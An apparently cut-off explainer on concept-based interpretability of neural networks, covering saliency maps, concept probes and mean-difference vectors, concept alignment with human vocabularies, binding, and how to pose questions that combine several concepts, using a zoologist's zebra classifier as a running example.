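# Concept-based explanations of neural networks, and whether people can ask a network questions that combine several concepts

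## What it means to explain a network in concepts

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "zebra", through a long series of arithmetic steps. A training procedure, not a programmer, determines these steps by adjusting millions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs match a large set of labelled examples. The trained network can be very accurate, but its users may still not know why a particular photograph received a particular label.

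Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence that tries to explain neural networks in terms of concepts, which are properties, objects or ideas that people have names for, such as "striped" or "wheels". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced its best-known method, and *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the work that appeared between 2017 and July 2023. Much of that work deals with one concept at a time, but people's questions often involve several. For example, a zoologist might ask whether a classifier needs both stripes and a horse shape before it outputs "zebra". This is a multi-concept question, meaning that its answer depends on a combination of concepts.

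### Layers, activations and class scores

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on 1.28 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Its input is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in total.

A layer is one stage of the computation that takes in a list of numbers and produces a new one. The first layer of ResNet-18 slides 64 small filters over the photograph. Each filter is a 7-by-7 patch of weights that yields a high number wherever the pixels beneath it match its pattern, so the layer produces one grid of responses per filter. Later layers apply filters to the previous layer's responses in the same way. The grids get smaller and the number of filters grows, until the last of these layers has 512 filters, each with a response at 49 positions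 (7 by 7). The network then averages each filter's responses over the 49 positions, which leaves 512 numbers.

The list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for a given input is its activation there. Weights stay the same from one photograph to the next; activations change. The last layer of ResNet-18 turns the 512-number activation z into a score for each class by a weighted sum. For zebras:

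score(zebra) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂ + b

The weights w and the constant b are specific to the zebra class, and each of the other 999 classes has its own. A final step, the softmax, converts the 1,000 scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the network predicts the class with the highest number.

It helps to split such a network in two at a chosen layer. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, write this as f = g ∘ h, where h computes the activation from the input and g computes the prediction from the activation. They define a concept as a function that gives every input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). "Wheels" therefore describes the photograph, whatever the network does with it. Finding out whether the activation contains anything corresponding to wheels takes separate work,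 because none of its 512 numbers comes with a name. Kim and colleagues describe an interpretation as a map from the network's numbers to the concepts people think in, and add that this map need not be perfect and cannot cover every human concept.

### Highlighted pixels and named concepts

The older way to explain an image classifier's output is a saliency map, which gives each pixel a weight for a class such as "zebra". In the simplest version, the weight is a derivative, which measures how much the zebra score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The viewer sees bright patches on the picture and has to work out what about them mattered.

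Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, computed a pixel map for a photograph that a classifier had labelled "Northern Flicker", a North American woodpecker. The map highlighted the head, above all the black eye and a red stripe. It didn't show whether the colour or the shape was decisive, or how much the head mattered relative to the feathers. Their pixel maps almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the bird. When the researchers split the same evidence by concept, they found that a dotted texture, mostly on the bird's torso, contributed most. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives a starker example, in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on one photograph look essentially the same.

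A named concept can identify what in an image affects the network's output, which a saliency map leaves unclear. It can also describe a whole class ("stripes raise the score for most zebra photographs"), whereas a saliency map covers a single picture and the viewer must generalise by eye. The person asking chooses the concept, and can choose one that the network's designers never labelled. Most important for multi-concept questions, named concepts can be combined into descriptions such as "striped and horse-shaped but not on grass", which there is no obvious way to express in highlighted pixels.

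Kim and colleagues compared concept scores and saliency maps in two experiments. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in the image, and varied how often the caption was right. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out which networks depended on the object and which on the caption. Concept scores closely matched the results. In the second experiment, fifty people looked at saliency maps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The published experiment showed people only saliency maps, not concept scores.

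Achtibat and colleagues showed people both concept and pixel explanations. They trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image, and asked participants to judge from an explanation whether the border had affected a prediction. With concept explanations, participants were right 89% of the time when the border had an effect and 73% of the time when it had none. With Grad-CAM, the best pixel method, they were right 75% and 53% of the time. Participants using another pixel method, Integrated Gradients, did little better than chance but reported the highest confidence. The concept explanations also scored lowest for clarity, so the improvement took some extra effort from participants, and the study covered a single artefact that they already knew about.

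One weakness of concept-based explanations is that they can contain only the concepts somebody thought to include. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) warn in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that several concepts may each be mildly relevant to a prediction while the critical one goes undiscovered.

### Explaining a finished network, or building one on concepts

The methods so far look for concepts in a trained network without changing it, which researchers call post-hoc explanation. This works on networks already in use and doesn't reduce their accuracy. Poeta and colleagues think its main drawback is that the network isn't guaranteed to use the concepts at all, since nobody trained it on them.

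The alternative is a concept bottleneck model, a network trained to predict named concepts first and compute its final answer from those predictions. "Striped" has its own place in the computation because a designer put it there. But this approach requires training a new network, and the original design needs training images labeled for every concept, which Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, count among the main limits of the approach. Poeta and colleagues therefore advise anyone choosing a method to first determine whether they can modify the network, which a zoologist using somebody else's classifier cannot do.

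### Four kinds of multi-concept question

A question can combine "stripes" and "a horse shape" in at least four ways, and evidence that answers one kind of question may have no bearing on another.

**Presence.** A person can look at the photograph to see whether stripes and a horse shape are both there. To check the network, researchers usually train a probe for each concept, which is a small classifier that reads the concept off the activations. They then combine the two yes-or-no outputs with "and". If both are yes, the information is available at that layer. This does not show that later layers use it, because a probe is trained separately from the network and may pick up a mere correlation, as Lee and colleagues note.

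The natural test of whether a prediction relies on two concepts is erasure, which means editing an activation so that a chosen concept can no longer be read from it, then checking whether the label changes. Erasing one concept at a time can mislead. Suppose a network outputs "zebra" whenever it detects either stripes or a horse shape. Erasing only one of them leaves the label unchanged because the other is still enough, so each concept looks irrelevant, even though erasing both changes the label.

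Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, make this their objection to earlier methods, which could not establish when several concepts are jointly necessary or jointly sufficient. They search instead for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep a prediction, and for the smallest sets whose erasure changes it. For some correctly labelled photographs of ships, keeping "harbour" was enough. An explanation of the other type paired "bay" with "countryside": the label changed when both were erased, and the smaller sets would not do it. (The activations pointed towards "bay" and away from "countryside", so a concept can count by its absence.)

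A concept can also contribute to a prediction without the network relying on it. In one classifier, Achtibat and colleagues found filters that responded to a watermark on photographs of safes and raised the score for "safe". When they set the 20 most relevant of these filters to zero, one after another, the classifier still recognised the safe.

Yeh and colleagues give an extreme example of concepts that work only in combination, which no list of separate importance scores would convey. In their example, a model's output is the exclusive-or of several independent yes-or-no features, each as likely to be on as off. With two features, the output is "yes" when exactly one is on. Someone who knows every feature can predict the output with certainty, but someone who knows all but one can do no better than a coin toss.

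A **change question** is about what the network would output in a specified case, possibly one that no photograph shows. For example, what would it output if the horse shape were there and the stripes were not? The label might become "horse", or something nobody expected. A reliance question instead starts from a prediction and is about which concepts the prediction depends on. Yeh and colleagues describe the general form of a change question as "what concepts to alter to change the outcome of the model". One can alter the photograph, for instance by generating a version without stripes, or alter the activation directly by steering, which moves it along a direction that stands for the concept. The two methods can give different outputs because a new photograph changes every layer, while an edited activation changes only the layers after the edit.

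**Binding** is the matching of properties to the objects that have them. A scene with a red square and a blue circle has the same list of properties as a scene with a blue square and a red circle. Telling the scenes apart requires a record of which property belongs to which object. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines both kinds of record mathematically. A feature code marks each property as present or absent in the scene, and an object code does the same for each combination of properties. Binding information is the information an activation contains about the object code.

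A picture of a brown horse next to a striped deckchair contains both a horse and stripes, but no zebra. The zebra question therefore also depends on whether the stripes are on the horse, which is the problem of binding. A network like ResNet-18 could lose this information when it averages each filter's responses over 49 positions. If one filter responds to stripes and another to horse shapes, the 512 averages that remain don't show whether the two responses came from the same place. The network keeps that information only if some filter already responds to striped horses.

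Vision transformers, a newer type of network, have a comparable weak point. Huang and colleagues found that in scenes with several objects, the single summary activation these networks compute for a whole image held less than half of the binding information, while the activations for the separate image regions together held nearly all of it. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions, shows a similar split. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, describe it as reliable on "red" and "square" separately but weak at telling which color belongs to which shape when it compares an image with a caption, even though a probe trained on its image activations alone can recover the pairing. Whether a binding question can be answered therefore depends on which activations we examine and how we examine them.

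### What a good answer must do

If the answer to the zoologist's question is "yes, it needs both", that answer should first of all be true of the network, a quality researchers call faithfulness. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) describes a faithful explanation as one whose steps match the network's own mechanisms as well as its input-output behaviour. For example, suppose a classifier depends on stripes and a grassy background. If nearly every zebra in the test photographs stands on grass, the explanation "stripes and a horse shape" will fit the outputs almost perfectly and still be wrong. The error will show up when the classifier is given a photograph of a zebra in a stable.

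The answer must also use the concepts as the person means them. For example, one filter in the classifier with the watermarked safes responded to thin white strokes, which were printed letters in photographs of safes, whiskers in photographs of pumas and threads in photographs of spider webs. Somebody who had seen only the safes might reasonably have named the filter "watermark", and would then have been confused to be told that the network uses watermarks to recognise pumas.

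The answer should also let the person predict new cases. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as the degree to which explanations help a person, or a language model standing in for one, predict a model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In forward simulation, one predicts the output for an input from the input and its explanation. In counterfactual simulation, one sees an input with its output and explanation, then predicts what happens when the input changes. This is close to asking the person, instead of the network, a change question. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested saliency maps on users. The maps helped participants notice some features the network was sensitive to, but gave very limited help in predicting its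 output for new images.

An answer can meet one of these demands and fail another. A printout of every weight in ResNet-18 would describe the network accurately, but no one could use it to predict the network's behavior. The mistaken explanation about stripes and horse shapes would work well for prediction until the network was tested on the zebra in the stable.

To ask a network a question that combines several concepts, a person first chooses concepts that mean the same to them and the network, finds them in the activations, and checks each one separately before combining them. They then write the question as a logical formula and test which sets of concepts the prediction depends on. People who can train a new network can instead build the concepts in from the start, and other methods let people ask about internal states in ordinary language. With any of these approaches, the last step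 is to find out whether people can use the answers.

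## Choosing concepts that mean the same to the person and the network

An explanation that mentions "stripes" helps the zoologist only if the word refers to what the zoologist means by it. Researchers call this requirement concept alignment. A concept in the explanation must match a concept in the person's mind closely enough that both can share a name. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from value alignment, the better-known aim of giving AI systems human values. They argue that concepts must be aligned first, because two parties can hardly agree on what matters while they use the same words for different things.

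Kim and colleagues describe a map from a network to human concepts. Because nobody can list all human concepts, they let users define a concept by examples. For "curly", a user might collect pictures of hairstyles and textures. In some of their experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

A concept defined by a set of examples includes everything the examples have in common, even features the person choosing them did not intend. Kim and colleagues built a concept vector for "CEO" from photographs and then sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to it. The three most similar pictures showed pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs. Someone asking whether a network relies on "CEO" would probably not mean to include pinstripes.

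### A definition based on change

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) define a match more exactly in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*. They imagine a network and a person given the same photograph. The network turns it into activations, from which an explanation method extracts a list of variables, Z. The person turns it into named concepts, H, such as colour or shape. The problem is to say when the name of one of the person's concepts can also be used for one of the variables.

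Suppose the person has a set of knobs, one for each concept in H, and a screen that displays the variables in Z. Turning the "stripes" knob adds or removes stripes and leaves the rest of the scene alone. If the person can work out which variable responds, and how, then that variable can take the name "stripes". In symbols, each variable must have the form

Z_j = μ_j(H_π(j), N_j)

where π(j) is the human concept that variable j stands for, μ_j is the function that turns the concept into the variable, and N_j is random noise. Marconato and colleagues impose two conditions:

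- **No mixing.** While concept π(j) stays fixed, Z_j must not change, even if somebody forces the other concepts to change.
- **A steady direction.** As concept π(j) increases, the average value of Z_j must always rise or always fall.

Let s be the amount of stripes in a picture and h how horse-like the outline is, both between 0 and 1. A variable equal to 2s plus noise depends only on stripes and tends to rise as they increase. The variable 2s + h mixes two concepts. A value of 1.5 could mean many stripes and no horse (s = 0.75, h = 0) or a few stripes on a perfect horse (s = 0.25, h = 1). The variable 4s(1 − s) depends on stripes alone but has no steady direction. It equals 0.64 for both light striping (s = 0.2) and heavy striping (s = 0.8), so a person who saw only its value couldn't tell them apart. A variable can therefore be disentangled, meaning that it doesn't mix concepts, and still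 be hard to interpret, although many researchers had treated disentanglement as a sign of interpretability.

The word "forces" in the first condition matters because stripes and horse shapes nearly always occur together in photographs of zebras. A variable that follows horse shapes would therefore look like a good detector of stripes until somebody changed either the stripes or the shape and kept the other the same. Rane and colleagues mention a classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the animals.

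Mixing can happen even when people have labelled every training image. Marconato and colleagues describe a test in which researchers trained variables for shape and size on pictures of simple white figures on a black background, with full labels for both concepts. A second classifier, given only those variables, could tell with better-than-chance accuracy whether a figure was nearer the top-right or the bottom-left corner, so the variables also carried information about position. This is called concept leakage, and it can make the answer to a two-concept question misleading. If the "stripes" variable also carries some information about horse shapes, erasing it removes information about both, and a network that depends only on the horse shape will appear to need stripes as well.

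Some concepts can't change separately from each other. Heating metal changes its colour, and anyone who understands "temperature" expects that. Marconato and colleagues handle such cases by matching blocks of variables to blocks of concepts, provided the person can anticipate how a change in one block will appear in the other. They admit there is no general way to say which changes people can anticipate, and leave that to user studies.

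Alignment and faithfulness are different properties. A variable can match the zoologist's idea of stripes perfectly without playing any part in the network's predictions, and a variable that reproduces the network's computation exactly may match nothing the zoologist has a name for. The two are related in practice, though, because translating a network's activations into a person's concepts takes far fewer labels when the activations already match those concepts. In a simple case with ℓ independent yes-or-no concepts, Marconato and colleagues estimate that finding the right translation can take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples without alignment, and a number proportional to ℓ with it. For ten concepts, that is up to 1,024 examples compared with a number on the order of ten.

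### Whose concepts

The vocabulary H in this definition belongs to one person. A pathologist may need the concept "intraepithelial" (within the layer of cells that lines an organ) to follow an explanation that would mean nothing to the patient. A colour-blind person has different colour concepts from most people. Rane and colleagues cite a finding from developmental psychology that young children who watch somebody pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one believe the tall glass holds more. The child and an adult can both use the word "more", but the child lacks the adult's concept of volume.

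Experiments have measured how much people differ. In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one that fits least well with the other two. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a large collection of such choices about everyday objects in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They estimated that even a perfect model of people in general could predict only about 68% of the answers, because people disagree with one another.

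Pointing at examples doesn't fully settle what somebody means. Rane and colleagues cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and further pointing wouldn't show which. A folder of zebra photographs labelled "striped" has a milder form of this problem, since "high-contrast" and "black and white" fit the photographs equally well. Rane and colleagues note that people get round this by spotting misunderstandings and adjusting what they mean as they interact.

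Perfect alignment is not necessary. Marconato and colleagues point out that people communicate well enough with words they understand slightly differently, and that only the concepts that appear in an explanation have to match. For a network that sorts apples into ripe and unripe, it may not matter whether "blue" means the same to the person and the network. Even when the concepts match perfectly, people can misread an explanation because they are inattentive or confused, or because it contains too much information, so researchers still have to test explanations on users.

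### How closely models' concepts match people's

Since 2025 several groups have measured how closely the concepts of language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word of a text, match those of people. The broad categories agree fairly well. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used 1,049 items in 34 categories from three psychology studies of the 1970s, in which people had rated how good an example of its category each item was, such as a robin as an example of "bird". The researchers sorted each model's activations for these items into as many groups as there were human categories, then compared the two groupings on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. More than 40 models averaged about 0.45 using their fixed, context-free representations of words, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large,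 an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size.

The models did much worse on typicality, the sense in which a robin is a better example of a bird than a bat is. Most had a correlation below 0.2 with people's ratings.

Xu and colleagues got closer to human judgments. They gave LLaMA3-70B, an open model released in 2024, a definition preceded by a few examples of definitions and matching words. From the activations that the model used to produce its answers, they predicted people's ratings on 52 scales, such as the speed of different animals. The correlation was above 0.5 for 48 of the scales, and the median was 0.82. The two studies used different ratings and different parts of the models. Shani and colleagues' typicality figures come from context-free word representations, whereas Xu and colleagues used activations computed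 from a definition in context. A poor match in one part of a model therefore doesn't rule out a good match elsewhere in it.

On the odd-one-out task, LLaMA3-70B's activations predicted 52% of people's choices, where guessing would give 33% and the ceiling was the 68% mentioned above. The predictions were worst when people chose by colour or texture. The zoologist's concept, stripes, is a texture, though an image classifier wouldn't be limited, as LLaMA3-70B was, by learning only from text. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a larger odd-one-out study by Du and colleagues, with 4.7 million judgments on 1,854 objects from people and from two older models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The researchers summarised each set of judgments in 66 dimensions. The models' dimensions were easy to name ("animal-related", "fine-grained pattern") and matched the human ones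 well.

A model can give answers similar to people's but relate the items to one another differently. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared people's and models' judgments of sentences, including sarcasm and Gen Z slang. The judgments correlated fairly strongly, and GPT-4's were closest to people's. But in a comparison of how the judgments related the sentences to one another, models agreed with people less than people agreed among themselves.

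Chess engines allow a sharper comparison because players have precise names for many of their ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that many human chess concepts can be read from the activations of AlphaZero, a program trained only on games against itself. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for six such concepts, including control of the centre, in a strong engine with 18 layers. In the early layers, their best method recognised well-defined concepts with 80 to 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy was typically 50 to 65%, and guessing would give 50%.

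Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the engine's representations become less human as they become more useful for choosing moves. The result could also mean that the engine still represents the concepts in a form that these probes can't detect. The probes were also less reliable on unfamiliar positions. On 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in random places, the best method lost between 4 and 11 percentage points, depending on the concept, so what it had learned to recognise was partly tied to standard positions.

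### Concepts that people have no word for

Been Kim, the lead author of the work on concept activation vectors, thinks it is a mistake to look only for human concepts. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) drew one circle for the human vocabulary, H, and another for the machine's, M. The part of M outside H contains what a network has learned but people have no word for. Kim's example is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which players still discuss and cannot quite generalise from.

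Kim argues for teaching people concepts that the machine has and they lack, which lie in the part of the machine's representations (M) outside human ones (H). Unexpected behaviour is likely to come from that part of M, and methods that treated M and H as the same have a poor record. In 2018, Kim and colleagues found that some saliency maps look virtually identical whether they come from a trained network or from one with randomised weights. Kim compares teaching these concepts to explaining the Korean word "jeong", an affection that grows slowly and is never romantic, to someone who would first need to learn a good deal about Korean culture.

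It is hard to verify that a person has learned something no person knew before, so Kim chose chess, which has clear winners, ratings and acknowledged experts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected. They looked for candidate concepts, which were directions in its activations that were stronger throughout the preferred sequence. They kept a candidate only if example positions helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero with new positions of the same type, a test that removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped candidates that could be reconstructed equally well from human games and from AlphaZero's own.

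Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved. One went from 0 correct out of 12 to 5 out of 12, and the smallest gain was from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample was tiny, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and the exercise may simply have encouraged the players to look for odd moves.

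The grandmasters learned from examples, without names or descriptions. Schut and colleagues themselves found it hard to say what two puzzles for the same concept had in common. This makes multi-concept questions difficult to write, because people can't easily use "and" or "not" with a pattern they recognise but can't name.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for such patterns. They prefer new words to long descriptions in ordinary ones, which they say are cumbersome and don't combine the way short words do, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". They think people's and models' vocabularies are more likely to diverge than converge once models outperform people, since people by definition can't yet do what such a model does. Others expect the vocabularies to converge as models grow.

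A familiar word can also have a meaning for a network that people would not expect. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of a small language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. They adjusted only the numbers that represent that word, until asking for an answer of that kind produced a single sentence. When they asked the model for synonyms of the new word, one of its suggestions was "lack". They then asked the original model for "a lack answer", and its responses shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a much larger model, from 37 sentences to 4.

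### What people mean by "A and B"

Two concepts may each mean the same to a person and a network, but their combination may not. In logic, "A and B" applies to whatever is both A and B. If membership is a matter of degree, a common rule takes the smaller of the two degrees, so nothing can be a better example of "A and B" than of A or of B.

*On the Adequacy of Prototype Theory as a Theory of Concepts* (Osherson and Smith, 1981) showed that people can judge something to be a better example of a combined concept than of its parts. A guppy is a poor example of a pet compared with a dog, and a poor example of a fish compared with a trout, but it's an excellent example of a pet fish. An apple with stripes is a better example of a striped apple than of an apple. Suppose people rate a guppy 0.3 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish. Taking the smaller number gives 0.3 for "pet fish" and multiplying the two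 gives 0.15, but the rating should be near 1.

The guppy judgments concern how typical something is, but people's judgments of whether something belongs to a category at all can also depart from the logical "and". In *Overextension of Conjunctive Concepts*, Hampton (1988) asked participants whether items belonged to one category, to another, and to the two combined in a phrase such as "sports which are games". Participants commonly accepted items in the combination that they had rejected from one of its parts. For example, people who denied that chess was a sport could still accept it as a sport which is a game.

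When the zoologist asks whether a network needs "stripes and a horse shape", the phrase has at least two readings. On the logical reading, the picture must pass separate tests for stripes and for a horse shape. On another, it must look like a striped horse, which is a concept with its own typical and untypical examples. The quagga, an extinct kind of zebra, had stripes only on the front of its body. A zoologist might hesitate to call it a striped animal and still accept it as a striped horse. The logical formula would then leave out an animal that the question was meant to include.

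The logical reading is easier to work with because two well-defined concepts can be reused in many questions, while the other reading needs a new set of examples for every combination. Adding two concept vectors inside the network is a third operation, and its result may not match either reading.

### Agreeing on the concepts before asking

The zoologist can deal with much of this before examining the network. The first step is to define each concept in writing, precisely enough to settle borderline cases, such as whether "striped" includes a tabby cat or the shadow of a fence on a white horse. Several people then label the same photographs independently, using only these definitions. The photographs should include plain horses and striped fish as well as zebras, so that the labels show whether people are responding to the stripes or to the animal.

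Raw agreement can flatter the labellers when a concept is rare. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of photographs on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. Suppose each labeller calls 20 of 100 photographs striped, and they agree on 90 of the 100. By chance they would agree on 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), so κ is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. Despite the 90% agreement overall, they agree on only 15 of the 25 photographs that at least one of them calls striped.

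The photographs that labellers disagree about show where the definition is vague. After revising it, the zoologist should test the new wording on fresh photographs, because the labellers will remember the old ones. Some disagreements will remain whatever the wording, for instance if specialists and laypeople use a word differently. Keeping two concepts is then better than averaging them, since the explanation has to match its readers' vocabulary.

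Labels from other people are cheaper than the zoologist's own, but Marconato and colleagues doubt that crowd workers can provide them for tasks that need expertise. Labels from online sources or language models may miss a necessary concept or blend several meanings. As a compromise, they suggest training a concept detector on general labels and then adjusting it with a few labels from the person who will use it.

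The labellers should also judge the combination separately, without looking back at their earlier answers. If they often accept a photograph as a "striped horse" after rejecting it as "striped" or "horse-shaped", the zoologist has to decide, before querying the network, whether "striped horse" means photographs given that label or photographs labelled both "striped" and "horse-shaped".

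## Finding a concept inside the network

With a written definition of "striped" and a set of labelled photographs, the zoologist can start looking for stripes in the classifier. Most methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations, such as ResNet-18's final 512 numbers. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. A concept vector v points along that direction, and the dot product

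v · z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v₅₁₂z₅₁₂

measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation z. Canizales and colleagues use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors and so always lies between −1 and 1.

A network can learn more features than a layer has numbers, so there may be no single number that responds to stripes and nothing else. Experiments on small artificial networks suggest that networks do this by giving features directions that are almost perpendicular to one another, so that each number takes part in many features. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) relies on this idea to compute concept vectors quickly.

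### Training a probe on examples

The original method, from Kim and colleagues, needs photographs that show a concept, such as stripes, and photographs chosen at random. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records each photograph's activations z at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The classifier finds weights v and a constant b such that v · z + b is positive for striped photographs and negative for the others. The points where v · z + b equals zero form a flat boundary between the two sets. The vector v, which Kim and colleagues call a concept activation vector, is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) report in *Explaining Explainability* that, in practice, these classifiers sort 80 to 95% of examples correctly.

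Training one probe on 512 numbers takes very little computation, but other layers are much larger. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, produces 100,352 numbers, and some recent image models have layers with more than a million. The computation adds up because analysts repeat the training for every concept, every layer and many random sets.

### Subtracting one average from another

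A cheaper method averages the activations of the striped photographs (μ₁) and of the others (μ₀), and takes the difference:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

This needs one pass through the activations and no training. Schmalwasser and colleagues subtract the average activation over all the photographs instead of μ₀, which changes the vector's length but not its direction. With 60 concept photographs and 60 random ones per vector, their method was on average 46.4 times faster than training a support vector machine, the classifier most often used as a probe. They show that the two methods agree if both sets of activations follow normal distributions that spread equally in every direction, and if nearly all the examples help determine the classifier's boundary, as tends to happen in very large layers.

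Real activations often vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose a layer computes only two numbers per photograph, with an average of (3, 1) for striped photographs and (1, 1) for the rest. Within each group, the first number has a variance of 2 and the second a variance of 1. Their covariance is 1, so they tend to rise and fall together, perhaps because both respond to contrast. The mean difference is (2, 0), which points along the first number alone.

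For two normally distributed groups with the same spread, the best linear probe is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups. Here Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and w is (2, −2). This direction is 45 degrees away from the mean difference. The second number tells us nothing about stripes by itself, since its average is the same in both groups, but subtracting it removes some of the variation that contrast adds to the first number.

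Suppose the later layers compute the zebra score as z₁ + z₂. The table compares the two directions as ways to detect stripes and as ways to change the score. It assumes that each group has the same number of photographs and that the threshold is halfway between the averages.

| | Mean difference | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity read from the activation | z₁ | z₁ − z₂ |
| Gap between the group averages | 2 | 2 |
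| Standard deviation within each group | 1.41 | 1 |
| Photographs sorted correctly | 76% | 84% |
| Change in zebra score after moving one unit along the direction | +1 | 0 |

The probe is better at detecting stripes. But moving activations along its direction would not change the score, so an analyst might conclude that the network ignores stripes, even though striped photographs score two points higher on average than unstriped ones.

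### Reading a concept and changing it

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found this divergence in real image classifiers. They measured the true direction of a concept by making pairs of images with and without it, for example by adding a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions, and recording how the activation changed. On three datasets, in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older classifier, the mean difference was closer to the true direction than the probe was, while the probe separated the examples better. Putting the activations on a common scale before training brought the probe closer to the true direction, but not as close as the mean difference. They recommend probes for deciding whether a concept is present, and mean differences for uses that depend on the exact direction, such as measuring how sensitive a prediction is to the concept.

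In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (November 2026), Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between the two, in language models. They added a term to the probe formula:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

I is the identity matrix, and the larger λ is, the less differences in spread affect the result. When λ is very large, the result points in almost the same direction as the mean difference. In the two-number example, setting λ to the average variance, 1.5, gives a direction 22 degrees from the mean difference, and setting it to 15 gives one less than 4 degrees away.

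Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values of λ, and the mean difference itself, on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which have 8 to 12 billion weights. The concepts were the truthfulness of answers and the sentiment of reviews. They measured how well each direction read a concept by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5. To measure steering, they added the direction to the activation and recorded how far the model shifted towards true answers or positive words. Stronger steering disturbs more of the model's behaviour, so they compared the directions at strengths that changed its predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

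Reading worked best when λ was close to the average variance, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. The best λ was larger for steering than for reading in all three models and for both concepts. This also held in 59 of 60 combinations when the researchers varied the layer, and in a control that used matching texts for reading and steering.

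How well a probe worked for steering depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction that worked best as a probe had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the mean difference. Most of its length pointed elsewhere, and the limit on side effects allowed steering only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong to compensate. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27 to 56% better. With matching texts, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

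Sadeghi and Becker tested only a few concepts in three fairly small models, and they measured shifts in probability, which need not change a model's answer. Still, their result agrees with what Pahde and colleagues found in image classifiers. The zoologist should therefore keep two vectors for stripes, a probe to detect stripes in the activation and a mean difference to test what happens when they become stronger or weaker.

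### Turning a caption into a vector

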